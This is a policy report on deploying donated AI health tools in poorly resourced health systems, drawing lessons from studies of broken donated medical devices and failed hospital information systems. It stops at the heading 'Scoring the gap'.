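# Safely deploying AI systems where local oversight and maintenance capacity are thin

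## Who brings AI tools to poorly supported health systems, and what support is missing

Clinics in poorer countries get much of their equipment and software from abroad. A foundation, aid agency or company pays for it and a ministry or hospital receives it, but local people have to make sure it works, repair it and stop using it if it does harm. For decades, these clinics received technology such as X-ray machines, incubators and record systems. They now also receive artificial intelligence (AI) tools that read medical images, suggest diagnoses to nurses or answer pregnant women's questions over the phone.

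An accurate AI tool can still be unsafe if nobody nearby notices and acts when patients change, cameras age, the company updates its software or the connection fails. Large hospitals in rich countries employ people to do this, and they also have maintenance contracts and a regulator that can order a product off the market. Many of the clinics now receiving AI tools have little of this support. In this report, "thin capacity" means too few people, too little money or too little legal power locally to check, repair or stop a tool.

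### Who controls what

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, an initiative to bring AI into primary care in several African countries, starting with Rwanda. The host is the ministry, hospital or clinic network that receives and uses a tool, in this case the Rwandan health ministry and its clinics. A host decides which rooms a tool goes into and which staff use it. It can also refuse the tool, but a ministry that has just lost part of its budget may not feel free to turn down a gift.

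The foundation is a donor. Donors pay for a tool or give it away, so they have a large say in when a project starts, when the money stops and what counts as success. OpenAI supplies technology, which makes it a vendor, the organisation that builds or supplies a tool and controls its updates. Other firms may well build the application that a nurse sees. The vendor has more control than the maker of an X-ray machine had, because a hospital could keep using the machine after its maker went bankrupt. If the AI tool runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can change it overnight in every clinic at once, and the host has no copy to fall back on.

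OpenAI is both a supplier and a donor, since part of the money and technology is its own gift. Anthropic, another AI company, has the same two roles in its partnership with the Gates Foundation. Quartz reported that the foundation brings grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic contributes credits for using its Claude model and time from its technical staff. The people best placed to find the product's faults then work for the organisation that gains if clinics come to depend on it, though there is nothing sinister in a company giving away what it makes. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, who chairs the foundation, has conceded a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry.

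A regulator is the public authority that decides which medical products people may sell and use. In principle it can demand evidence, carry out inspections and order a product's sale or use to stop, but how much of this it can do depends on its legal powers and staff. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore grades national regulators by maturity level. The health worker makes the last check and decides whether a tool's output reaches the patient, often in a few minutes while other patients wait. Patients have the least control, because they can stay away or ignore the advice but may not know that software played a part in it.

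### What the tools do

Image readers for tuberculosis are trained on thousands of labelled chest X-rays and score how likely a new X-ray is to show the disease. Somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive, and staff send everyone above it for a laboratory test. Readers for eye disease work the same way on photographs of the retina, most often to find damage from diabetes. A threshold that suits one population and one make of camera may not suit another. Zhuang (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?*, reviewed 24 studies and concluded that applications built on data from rich countries need recalibrating before they will work elsewhere. This was a scoping review, which maps existing research, so it supports the warning but does not estimate how much accuracy a host should expect to lose.

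Clinical decision support is software that advises health workers on diagnosis, treatment or referral during care. Newer versions use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text. The model works from a complaint the worker types in or from the notes of the visit, and may suggest possible diagnoses, a question the worker didn't ask or a reason to refer the patient. Among the health projects that the Gates Foundation wants to support, Pollard mentions a tool that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms. AI Consult, the subject of a trial in Kenya, is a similar tool. GeekWire reported that the Horizon1000 partners have promised to align their tools with national clinical guidelines. Rwanda is also developing decision support for more than 60,000 community health workers, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*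 (2026). These workers go from house to house and have to judge, often without a test or a nearby doctor, whether a fever needs prompt care. Gates met one of them in Mwulire, Rwanda, and writes in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) that he would like her phone to help her spot dangerous patterns, know when to refer patients and foresee which medicines are about to run out.

LLMs are harder to check than image readers. A clerk can compare an image reader's numerical tuberculosis score with the laboratory result, but an LLM's reply is free text about one patient, so someone with clinical training has to read and assess it.

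Patient chatbots use the same kind of model but reply directly to patients, who decide whether to act on the advice without a health worker involved. Gates told Reuters, in an interview carried by Zawya, that Horizon1000 would probably concentrate on advising pregnant women and people with HIV before they reach the clinic, particularly where they and the clinic staff speak different languages. In Nigeria, the Gates Foundation and the mobile phone company MTN are spending $25 million over four years on a maternal health platform that combines AI tools with phones and connectivity. *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) gives a target of 500,000 women by 2030, or about $50 a woman, including phone access.

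Some tools fit none of these groups. In June 2025, staff at Lagos University Teaching Hospital demonstrated a sensor that uses AI to track a baby's vital signs and the mother's contractions during labour. A photograph of the sensor appears on the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page. Anthropic plans to help health ministries use their data to assign staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. Mistakes in this kind of planning don't directly affect any single patient, which probably makes them harder to notice.

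### Money arriving, money leaving

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the rough split: 40% for education, 40% for health, 10% for farming, and 10% for digital foundations such as datasets in languages that current models handle badly. The health share, about $400 million, also covers drug and vaccine discovery, so not all of it will reach clinics.

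Horizon1000 is smaller and more concrete. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes $50 million of funding, technology and technical support from the two partners, who aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That averages $50,000 a clinic, but nobody has published how much is cash and how much is software access. HLTH names Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. Anthropic's partnership with the foundation is worth $200 million over four years. The largest part goes to health in low- and middle-income countries, and the rest includes school tutoring and job programmes in the United States. The three sums can't safely be added together, because the foundation is a party to all of them and has not said how far they overlap.

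Meanwhile other donors are cutting health aid. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, estimates in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) that health aid fell by 12% in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by a further 5% in 2026. The Gates Foundation's earlier estimate for 2025, which Reuters reported in January, was a fall of just under 27%. Britain cut $891 million in 2026 and the United States $668 million. Together, those cuts are nearly eight times what the foundation's AI pledge would supply for health in a year if it spent the money evenly. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that bilateral health aid, which was $17.6 billion in 2024, will fall to its lowest level in almost two decades. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion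 in 2025* (2026) reports that donor governments gave a quarter less for HIV in 2025 than the year before, a loss of $2.1 billion.

Gates has argued that AI can help the hardest-hit countries get back on track. But Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, says in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have withdrawn. Suzman is plainly right about the overall sums. Gates could still be right about particular clinics, if a tool helps the remaining staff do more. But aid also paid for some of the nurses, fuel and laboratory supplies that a tool depends on, and a program that recommends a test is of little use where the test has run out.

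Loans are filling part of the gap. IHME estimates that health funding from regional development banks rose by 32%, or $270 million, in 2026, with an emphasis on strengthening health systems. Such funding could pay for technicians, but governments have to repay much of it, and a ministry that borrows to buy an AI tool will owe the money whether or not the tool works. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, reports that the terms of the new deals are largely undisclosed and that civil society experts fear countries will exchange grants for debt.

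### Four things to count

A ministry can do more with four separate counts than with a general finding of "weak capacity," which is too vague to act on. A place may do well on one count and badly on another, and the remedies differ.

The first thing missing is people who can check a tool's output, and the nearest current figure for them is the number of health workers. Rwanda has one for every 1,000 people, while WHO recommends about four, and closing the gap at the present pace would take 180 years, according to Gates (2026) in *Expanding access to health care through AI*. He gives this shortage as the reason to bring AI in, but it is an equally good reason to worry, because it also leaves fewer people to catch the tool's mistakes. He would presumably reply that a fallible tool may still be better than an exhausted nurse working alone, since WHO estimates that poor-quality care contributes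 to between 6 and 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. Measuring whether the tool is better in a given clinic also takes people. Gates expects a typical visit to become about twice as fast, but if clinics use the time saved to see more patients, none of it goes to checking.

The shortage of repair technicians is harder to quantify. OpenAI and Gates both gave figures for sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of health workers, one 5.6 million and the other nearly 6 million, but neither gave one for technicians. The useful figures are local counts of how many clinics each engineer looks after and how many days it takes to get a faulty device working again. A local engineer can replace a tablet, router or battery, but if the AI model starts giving worse answers, the engineer can only report it and wait for the vendor to fix it.

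Electricity, data, licences, spare parts and retraining need funding that continues after the donor's money stops. According to IHME, total health spending per person in low-income countries, including aid, fell by an average of 3% a year between 2024 and 2026, even though governments raised their own spending per person by 8% a year. In lower-middle-income countries, total spending per person grew by 1%. Donors should therefore not assume that a host in the poorest group will find the money later, however willing it is. Neither OpenAI nor Gates said in January who would pay for Horizon1000's tools after 2028.

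A regulator's legal power to inspect or stop an AI tool is best measured with four yes-or-no questions. Can it demand the vendor's test results? Can its staff enter a clinic and look at the tool in use? Can it order the tool switched off? Would a company in another country have to obey that order? If every answer is no, the regulator cannot do the job with any number of staff, and even if every answer is yes, it may still lack staff. International figures are little help because WHO's grading deals mainly with medicines and vaccines. Zhuang's review ended with a call for regulation and global surveillance of health AI. OpenAI, Gates and Anthropic all wrote about working with governments when they announced the programmes they fund, but none of them mentioned a regulator.

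The Gates Foundation does treat local capacity as part of its work. In its *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman wrote that lasting progress depends on strengthening that capacity. The foundation is putting $7.5 million into an AI "scaling hub" in Rwanda and, with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, funds locally led evaluations of health tools. Evaluations help with checking tools, but not with repairing them or with the law. Neither repair nor law appears in the four headings of the billion-dollar pledge, though one of the headings could include money for them.

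### An example district

National averages don't show how a shortage affects daily work, so this example describes a single district. The district and its numbers are invented. It has 40 public clinics that together handle 500,000 visits a year, and it employs one equipment engineer and one data officer. The national regulator only checks import papers.

Each of the district's 40 clinics sees 50 patients a day, which adds up to 500,000 visits over a year of 250 working days. Suppose a donor offers LLM decision support for every visit. At two minutes to check each reply against the notes, checking them all would take about 16,700 hours a year, the full-time work of nine people. The data officer, doing nothing else, could read about one in nine, and would need clinical training to judge them. Suppose also that one visit in 10,000 ends in serious harm because of the tool. The district would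 have 50 cases a year, but each clinic would have only a little more than one, so no nurse would see enough of them to suspect a pattern.

The district's one engineer can spend about six days a year on each clinic, before subtracting travel time, and already has refrigerators, sterilisers and generators to look after. If the district received Horizon1000's average amount per clinic for its 40 clinics, the package would be worth $2 million, but the district could not use any part that came as software credits to hire a second engineer.

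The regulator would see the import papers for an X-ray machine with built-in software that detects tuberculosis, but not the update that changed the software six months later. A chatbot that patients open on their own phones has no import papers.

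## What studies of donated medical devices found

Hospitals in poorer countries were receiving donated machines long before anyone offered them AI, and researchers have visited many of these hospitals to count what still works. Their counts suggest that about 40% of the equipment is broken, though people who write about the subject often say that most of it is. The 40% figure combines donated machines with ones the hospitals bought themselves.

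### How much equipment is out of service

The largest body of evidence is a set of hospital inventories from sixteen countries, dating from 1986 to 2010, that list 112,040 pieces of medical equipment. The published out-of-service rate for the developing countries among them is 38.3%, which covers equipment that was present but unusable for any reason. National rates ran from under 1% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela. Rates varied less by type of machine, from 32% for anaesthesia machines to 47% for X-ray machines.

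The arithmetic is slightly off because the 42,925 items out of service are 38.3% of the whole list, and about 7% of the list comes from richer countries. If all the broken items were in poorer countries, the rate there would be about 41%. "About 40%" is fair either way.

*Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018) reports a survey of 3,421 pieces of equipment in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia between 2010 and 2012, which recorded whether each piece was donated, purchased or loaned. In the first year after arrival, donated equipment was more likely to be out of service than the rest, presumably because hospitals choose more carefully when they are paying. Five to six years after arrival, purchased equipment was doing worse than donated equipment. This reversal is harder to explain. Hospitals may already have thrown out the worst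 donations by then, which would make donated equipment look more reliable than it was, and the survey can't rule this out because it looked at each machine only once. Loaned equipment did best, perhaps because the lender still owns it and has a reason to keep it running. Service contracts made a significant difference only for complex machines.

*The availability and functionality of medical equipment* (Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent count, made in mid-2023, of the major equipment in all eight comprehensive specialised hospitals of Ethiopia's Amhara region. Of 2,259 pieces, 572 (25.3%) did not work. The rate ran from 13.4% at the hospital in Dessie to 42.7% at the one in Debre Birhan, although all eight hospitals answer to the same regional health bureau. (The paper's discussion section gives almost 26%, and a range of 13.9% to 43.9%, which doesn't match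 its own counts.) The researchers suspect that planned maintenance, access to parts and skilled engineers account for much of the variation. These are the region's top hospitals, so we can infer little from these figures about its health centres.

### Devices that never start

A single rate of working devices does not distinguish machines that never went into regular use from those that worked for a while and then stopped. Other machines keep running but give wrong readings, and inventories list those as working.

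In 2000 a private group of North American philanthropists gave more than twenty oxygen concentrators to the Royal Victoria Teaching Hospital, the main referral hospital in the Gambia. Concentrators filter the nitrogen out of ordinary air. The donors had asked the hospital what it needed, and its chief executive requested concentrators because the hospital was short of oxygen. Each machine ran for about half an hour and stopped. After being left off for a while it would start, then stop again.

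For *Beyond good intentions* (2008), Howie, Hill and colleagues interviewed eight people about the episode, and a biomedical engineer on the team examined the machines. The machines needed 110 volts at 60 hertz, but the Gambian supply is 220 volts at 50 hertz. Local technicians had noticed the voltage mismatch and bought transformers for five or six of the machines, but a transformer lowers the voltage without changing the frequency, so the machines kept failing. Within weeks none was in use. Everyone involved meant well, but nobody on either side knew enough about the equipment to foresee the problem. One interviewee felt that a hospital in a poor country could not set conditions on a gift, not even that it come with a manual. A member of the team later saw the same failure in Papua New Guinea.

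The technology itself was sound. *Implementation and 8-year follow-up of an uninterrupted oxygen supply system* (Bradley, Light and colleagues, 2016) describes replacing oxygen cylinders with concentrators, installing backup power and training staff at a 42-bed hospital elsewhere in the Gambia. The system cut the cost of supplying oxygen by at least 51% over eight years. The Medical Research Council, a British research funder, ran the hospital, so the hospital probably had better engineering support than most.

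Other machines stay idle because no one on staff has learned to use them. Patel, Mercer and Mason (2010), in *Ophthalmic equipment survey 2010*, collected answers from 173 eye units, over two-thirds of them in Africa. One unit could not use its donated retinoscopes, which measure how an eye focuses light, because its staff had trained in a French system. The survey went out by email to professional networks, so its percentages show patterns rather than national rates. Green (2024), in *Good intentions, bad outcomes*, reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic some facilities still received donations without the training to use them or the money to maintain them.

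Some donated machines were not needed. Williams, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*, interviewed 57 staff at 23 sites in Ghana and photographed the devices they found. A laboratory technician described a chemistry analyser that had more capacity than the one in daily use but stood as a "white elephant" because nobody knew how to operate it. Other boxes in the store had been there for more than five years. At another site, two X-ray scanners shared one room. Visiting medical missions had left some equipment behind without checking that the hospital had the staff or money to run it. Recipients spoke better of donors who had asked first. WHO's *Guidelines for Health Care Equipment Donations* (2000) make real need the main condition of a gift, along with the expertise and means to operate and maintain it, which the Gambian hospital lacked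 despite its need.

### Devices that stop

Lack of spare parts and accessories accounted for 51% of the reasons for broken equipment in the Ethiopian hospitals, followed by difficulty with installation at 17%. One hospital had 800 pieces of equipment on its list and could obtain parts for about 20 a year. Managers had often set money aside for parts but found none to buy on the local market. Part of the trouble was the variety of brands. Microscopes alone came in more than twenty, and each new brand that donors add needs its own parts, which no local supplier will stock. Ethiopian guidelines call for two years of parts and a one-year warranty with each donation, but several people interviewed by Woldeyohanins and colleagues said that most donations arrive without them.

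Some makers also tie the buyer to their own supplies. Williams and colleagues describe laboratory analysers that accept only reagents from particular distributors. A donor may pay for the reagents during its programme, but afterwards the hospital has to buy them at whatever price the distributor sets.

Missing manuals make these problems worse. Only four of the eight Ethiopian hospitals had operating manuals for their equipment. *Need for Improvements in Medical Device Management in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Inagaki, Nakahara and colleagues, 2023) cites a Ugandan survey in which 86% of the equipment had no manual and 37% did not work.

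Where a hospital has no technician, even a simple fault can last for months. Thapa, Yih and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment*, quote a worker at a rural hospital in Nepal whose X-ray machine had failed. The worker said the central maintenance team had promised to come within two or three days but still had not arrived five months later. Slit lamps, the microscopes used to examine the eye, had gone unrepaired for more than a year in 59% of the government eye units, compared with 3% of private units and none of the charity units.

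Staff often did not record faults. Patel and colleagues found that 60% of eye units had no log for faulty equipment, and one unit's slit lamps had been out of order for over 15 years. A technician in Nepal complained that colleagues sometimes waited a month or two to report a broken machine. The Ethiopian hospitals had a national equipment database with 15 performance indicators, but staff used it only as an inventory. A notebook for recording faults would have been more useful, so missing records are the cheapest of these causes to fix.

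### Devices that run and mislead

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Health workers use the reading to decide who needs oxygen and who can go home. Skin pigment also affects how much light gets through, and on darker skin the device tends to read too high.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study from January 2026, tested five fingertip models from an English home-monitoring scheme for COVID-19. At the same true oxygen level, their readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, comparing the median tone of each group. These small differences matter because health workers act on a threshold. If a clinic gives oxygen to anyone who reads below 92%, a patient whose true level is 91% will show 92.5% on a device that reads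 1.5 points high, and will go without oxygen. Many sick patients are close to the threshold, so the study found that small differences in readings led to large differences in missed cases.

The best-known figures from hospital patients appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and are repeated in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. Among patients whose oximeter showed a safe-looking oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, direct measurement found a true level below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* says such missed cases can lead to late or inadequate treatment, discharge too soon and, eventually, more deaths.

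*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, a systematic review, found that 30 of 44 studies reported that pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen more in people with darker skin, and one reported less overestimation. The error was often small, many of the older devices are now obsolete, and the reviewers rated their overall certainty as moderate. The danger comes from staff not knowing about the error. A nurse who knows about it can allow for it, so the findings don't justify throwing oximeters away.

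*Providing oxygen to children and newborns* reports that worn filter beds and other faults had left oxygen concentrators in southwest Nigerian hospitals producing poor-quality oxygen. There was no low-oxygen alarm, and the nurses using the machines told the researchers that they had not known. Anyone inspecting the ward with a checklist would have marked the machines as working, because they were running and gas was coming out. The hospitals took the faulty ones out of use only after the researchers measured the oxygen.

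### Where the 70% figure comes from

The claim that 70% of donated equipment goes unused has changed as people repeated it. S. Yunkap Kwankam, an editor of WHO's 2000 guidelines, and WHO colleagues gave an early version in an article summarising the guidelines. The article puts the share of equipment lying idle in sub-Saharan Africa at "up to 70 per cent in some countries". This figure covers all equipment, bought or donated, and is a maximum for countries the article doesn't name. The article cites no survey for it.

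Howie and colleagues wrote in 2008 that up to 70% of equipment across sub-Saharan Africa goes unused. *Donations* (Cordero, Murray and Nkumbe, 2010) credited the WHO guidelines with an estimate that 70% or more of donated equipment is not in use, so 70% was now a minimum and applied to donated equipment instead of equipment across sub-Saharan Africa. The same year, WHO's director general told a conference that about 70% of the more complex devices do not function when they reach their destination. NHSScotland Assure's *Ethical Donations of Medical Equipment* (2025) still quotes the 70% figure as a WHO estimate for donated equipment, and *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026) gives 40% to 70% for all medical devices in low- and middle-income countries.

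The related claim that only 10% to 30% of donations ever become operational has a similar history. Kwankam's article applies it to *used* equipment, meaning machines that hospitals in rich countries have retired, and again cites no study. Scientific American's *Medical Equipment Donated to Developing Nations* applies the same range to donations in general.

Such figures can still be true of particular places. Scientific American also reports an actual count from seven hospitals in Haiti, where only 30% of 115 items donated after the 2010 earthquake were working. But donations after a disaster are hurried, and hospitals in Haiti can't represent those of a whole continent. In Ghana, Williams and colleagues start from a published figure of 72% of devices abandoned and reason that, if donors paid for every one of them, 90% of donated money is wasted. The 90% depends entirely on that assumption.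 Even the sounder 40% figure has been misreported. *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*, from the US National Academy of Medicine, gives it as the rate for donated equipment, although the inventories also counted purchased equipment.

Better inventories would still depend on what hospitals report, and hospitals tend to overlook equipment in storage. In Amhara, the regional database listed 10% of equipment as non-functional, but supervisors who visited hospitals found that 368 of 1,200 pieces (31%) did not work and another 64 had not been installed. The two sets of facilities differ, but probably not by enough to explain a threefold gap. Inventories also miss machines that hospitals have already thrown away. A 2011 review of the inventories identified no independent study that had followed a shipment of donated equipment from arrival to disposal, which is the only kind of study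 that could give a true success rate for donations. Even a true success rate would not show how useful a donation was. If 40 of 100 donated blood pressure cuffs fail, the hospital still has 60, but if it received a single X-ray machine and that fails, it has none.

### What training technicians achieved

Technicians usually blame a lack of parts, and in the survey by Emmerling and colleagues they named access to parts, accessories and consumables as the largest barrier to repair. But a volunteer repair project suggests that parts are not the main barrier. Between 2003 and 2008, about 100 engineers, technicians and students visited 60 hospitals in 11 countries and tried to repair 2,529 pieces of broken equipment. With a basic toolkit, internet access to experts and at most $50 for parts from local shops, they put 72% back into service. A quarter of the documented repairs needed only installation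 or user training.

These findings may be compatible. The volunteers left out machines that lacked only a consumable, and 38 of the 60 hospitals had one technical worker or none, so easy faults had piled up. A hospital with a competent technician has already fixed those, so its remaining broken equipment needs parts from abroad.

Volunteers can't stay, so the next step was to train local people. A short course seemed feasible because the volunteers' records showed that 107 basic skills, each teachable in an hour or two, covered two-thirds of their repairs, or a little under half of all the broken equipment they tried to fix. Engineers at Duke University built a curriculum around these skills and tested it in Rwanda. Malkin and Perry (2012), in *Evaluation of the impact of a new biomedical equipment technician curriculum*, found 9.6% of equipment out of service in critical clinical areas at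 hospitals with a trained technician and 14.8% at matched hospitals without one. Malkin and Whittle (2014), in *Biomedical equipment technician capacity building using a unique evidence-based curriculum improves healthcare*, found rates of 10.2% for 11 technicians with a year's training and 17.8% for 9 with none.

*Capacity building for medical equipment technicians improves healthcare* (Whittle and Malkin, 2014) compared 12 hospitals in Honduras and found 30% less out-of-service equipment where technicians were in a training programme, though lack of parts was still the greatest obstacle everywhere. The effect seems to last. *A sustainability evaluation of a biomedical technician training program in Honduras* (Emmerling, Sholar and Malkin, 2018) found that hospitals whose technicians had finished training two years earlier had 35% less out-of-service equipment than control hospitals of similar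 size.

All four of these studies share an author, Robert Malkin, whose group developed the training. The studies matched hospitals instead of assigning training at random, so well-run hospitals may have been more likely both to get a trained technician and to look after their machines.

In Nepal, a different team found a similar result. Thapa and colleagues checked 2,189 pieces of equipment in 22 rural hospitals, half of which had a technician. In the hospitals with a technician, 7% of the equipment was not working, compared with 14% in the others. There was no significant difference for X-ray equipment. The hospitals with technicians were also more likely to have enough spare parts (36% against 9%), and most had an assistant technician as well, so some of the gap must be due to the parts and the assistants. Still, results from two research teams in three countries point in the same direction,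 and it is hard to think of a reason why a trained technician would do no good.

How much good a technician can do depends on the surrounding conditions. In *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa*, Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues (2026) scored hospital repair workshops in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania on 186 items during a programme that supplied newborn-care equipment and trained staff. The median score rose from 28% in 2020–2021 to 50% in 2023. Availability of parts rose from under 5% to about 15%, which was still low. In the first round, hospitals with better workshops had slightly more working devices in their newborn units, but by 2023 this link had disappeared. The programme had also brought in new devices and better routines, which may have obscured the link. The result is at least a reason not to judge a maintenance programme by how well equipped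 its workshops are.

### Matching device failures to AI tools

Each cause of device failure has an equivalent in an AI tool. The last column of the table is a judgement about what clinic staff would probably see.

| What went wrong with the device | Equivalent in an AI tool | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voltage or frequency | The developer trained the model on other cameras, languages or patients | Often nothing, as the tool still gives an answer |
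| No spare parts or manual | The licence or free credits run out, or the vendor doesn't share test results and known faults | An error message in the first case, nothing in the second |
| No trained user | Staff don't know what a score means or when to overrule it | Very little, because the tool is easy to operate |
| No technician | Nobody nearby can measure the tool's accuracy | Nothing until a patient comes to harm |
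| No fault log | Nobody writes down wrong answers | Odd cases, scattered over many clinics |
| No matching need | The tool recommends a test or treatment that the clinic can't provide | Patients with a referral and nowhere to go |
| Wrong readings for some patients | Accuracy is worse for one group, and the average hides it | Nothing |

The comparison between AI systems and donated devices is weakest for spare parts, because software doesn't wear out and a new copy costs almost nothing. But anyone with the skill and a few dollars can repair a worn machine, as the volunteers did, while they can't repair a model that runs on the vendor's computers. Training local technicians, the remedy with the best evidence for devices, would therefore not fix a faulty model.

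The vendor's ability to change software remotely overnight would have been very useful in the Gambia, where the donors had to send a technical assistant, who couldn't solve the problem. But a bad update can cause the same fault in neighbouring clinics at once, so nurses can't borrow a working replacement from them as they could when one clinic's oximeter breaks.

The most important difference for safety is that software can fail without any visible sign. People notice when a broken X-ray machine produces no picture. If researchers counted working AI tools the way they have counted working X-ray machines, nearly every tool that turned on would pass. In this respect an AI tool is much more like a pulse oximeter, and probably harder to check. Researchers can catch an oximeter's error by comparing its reading with a blood sample, but there is often no such definite check for an LLM's advice.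 Even with the blood test available, clinicians saw oximeters misread patients with darker skin for several decades before the pandemic made it a widespread concern.

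## Why health information systems fail or cause harm

Computer systems for patient records, drug orders and monthly statistics are a closer precedent for AI than X-ray machines, because they depend on the data staff enter and on a supplier who can change them after delivery. Staff abandoned many of these systems, while others stayed in daily use and caused harm.

### Heeks's account of failure

*Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) distinguishes four kinds of failure. In a total failure, the system is never used or is dropped at once. In a partial failure, people use the system, but it misses its main goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a sustainability failure, the system works at first but stops after a year or so. In a replication failure, it works at its pilot site but nowhere else. *Information Systems and Developing Countries* (Heeks,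 2002) applies the scheme to poorer countries, with examples including touch-screen information kiosks in South Africa's North-West Province. Rural communities liked the kiosks at first, but nobody kept the content current or made it local, and they were gone within a year.

Nobody knows how common each kind is. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) repeats Heeks's 2003 estimate for government computer projects in developing countries: 35% total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. That estimate covers government projects of every sort, so applying it to health software stretches it, as people did with the 70% figure for donated equipment. Littlejohns, Wyatt and Garvican (2003), in *Evaluating computerised health information systems*, put failures at about three quarters of evaluated systems, but few systems had been evaluated. Heeks (2006), in *Health information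 systems*, called the evidence on failure rates weak but still judged failure an important problem.

Heeks attributes failure to the design–reality gap, the difference between what a system's design assumes and the conditions where it is installed. The risk of failure rises with the size of this gap, which has seven dimensions: information, technology, processes (how people do the work), objectives and values, staffing and skills, management and structures, and other resources (money and time).

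Heeks and colleagues illustrate the idea with two cases. ComputerLink connected 26 people with AIDS, living at home, to one another and to an encyclopaedia about the disease. It ran on basic equipment costing $350 a patient, needed one nurse occasionally, and supported things the patients already did, such as looking for information. Each patient used it about 300 times in six months. In the other case, technical staff at a British hospital designed an expert system, an early kind of AI program, to automate decisions around one diagnostic procedure. It needed more powerful computers than the hospital had, produced statistics that hardly anyone wanted, and alarmed doctors who thought human judgement essential. The hospital abandoned the pilot.

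A system whose design matched existing conditions exactly would change nothing, so Heeks and colleagues treat the gap between design and reality as a trade-off between benefit and risk. In both cases, the researchers knew how the project had ended before they described its gaps. This weakens the theory, because anyone who knows that a project failed can find a mismatch somewhere.

### The hospital system in Limpopo

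Limpopo, then called Northern Province, is one of the poorest parts of South Africa. In 1997 its health department began a project to computerise all 42 of its hospitals. Littlejohns and colleagues describe it as the biggest project of its kind in Africa. IBM won the contract for 134 million rand (nearly £14 million), which was 2.5% of the province's annual health and welfare budget, or about £330,000 per hospital. Computerising one large hospital usually cost around £33 million, although most of Limpopo's were smaller district hospitals.

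The system was meant to help staff with almost everything, including admitting and discharging patients, finding paper records, booking appointments, ordering tests, running the laundry and managing the hospital's finances. Each hospital's server would send a summary of every visit to a central computer and to any other hospital that had treated the patient. A pilot opened at Mankweng Hospital in September 1998, and the other 41 hospitals were to follow within 18 months.

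Mankweng hospital shared an electrical circuit with the local bakery, which caused damaging power surges when the bakers turned on their ovens in the morning. Building work at other hospitals delayed the computer networks. The developers didn't finish many of the promised modules in time, so some hospitals ran a reduced version alongside separate pharmacy and laboratory systems. When computers broke down, some hospitals went without them for up to six weeks. Health workers had more work at first and little preparation, because trainers started late and concentrated on how to operate the system, without explaining enough about why to use it.

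*Evaluation of Hospital Information System in the Northern Province in South Africa* (Mbananga, Madale and Becker, 2002), conducted for the Health Systems Trust, found that some nurses did not record discharges because they lacked computer skills or fell behind with data entry. Patients who had gone home therefore remained inpatients on the system and kept accumulating bed-days. This distorted the figures for occupancy and length of stay, and clerks sent out bills based on those bed-days. The evaluation suggests this may explain why patients appeared to owe more money at the hospitals with the system than at the others.

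The province had agreed to a randomised trial, which was rare for a computer system. The researchers interviewed 250 future users to find out what the trial should measure, then planned to install the system early in 12 hospitals and late in another 12. Random selection also meant that officials did not choose which hospitals went first, a sensitive decision around a national election.

Departures from the installation schedule then undermined the trial. Four hospitals in the late group got the system early. Mbananga and colleagues explain that these hospitals' existing computers could not cope with the year 2000 date change, while Littlejohns and colleagues say the hospitals were chosen for their adequate infrastructure. Four hospitals in the early group missed their turn, and a change of policy stopped installation before four more had received anything. One hospital closed. That left 8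 hospitals with the system and 15 without, so Littlejohns and colleagues must be mistaken when they write that all 24 had it.

After six months, neither group had done significantly better on any measure. The median outpatient visit at hospitals with the system took 1.25 hours before installation, 1.52 hours at three months and 1.39 hours at six. At the others it took 1.35, 1.25 and 1.34 hours. Registration clerks liked the system, and one said the computer showed where on the shelf to find a returning patient's card. With 8 hospitals in one group, frequent power cuts and only six months of follow-up, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison was also uneven, since the computerised hospitals had collected more revenue before installation.

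IBM's contract ended in 2000 with the system still not working everywhere. The next contractor, Ethniks, tried to replace the system instead of extending it, and within a year that effort was failing too. A formal review pointed to irregularities in the award of the £6.2 million second contract and recommended stopping payments and recovering the money. By then the head of the department and many of the project's senior supporters had changed. Littlejohns and colleagues blame, among other things, sponsors too attached to a project to judge it objectively and a reluctance to stop spending on a failing project.

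### Scoring the gap

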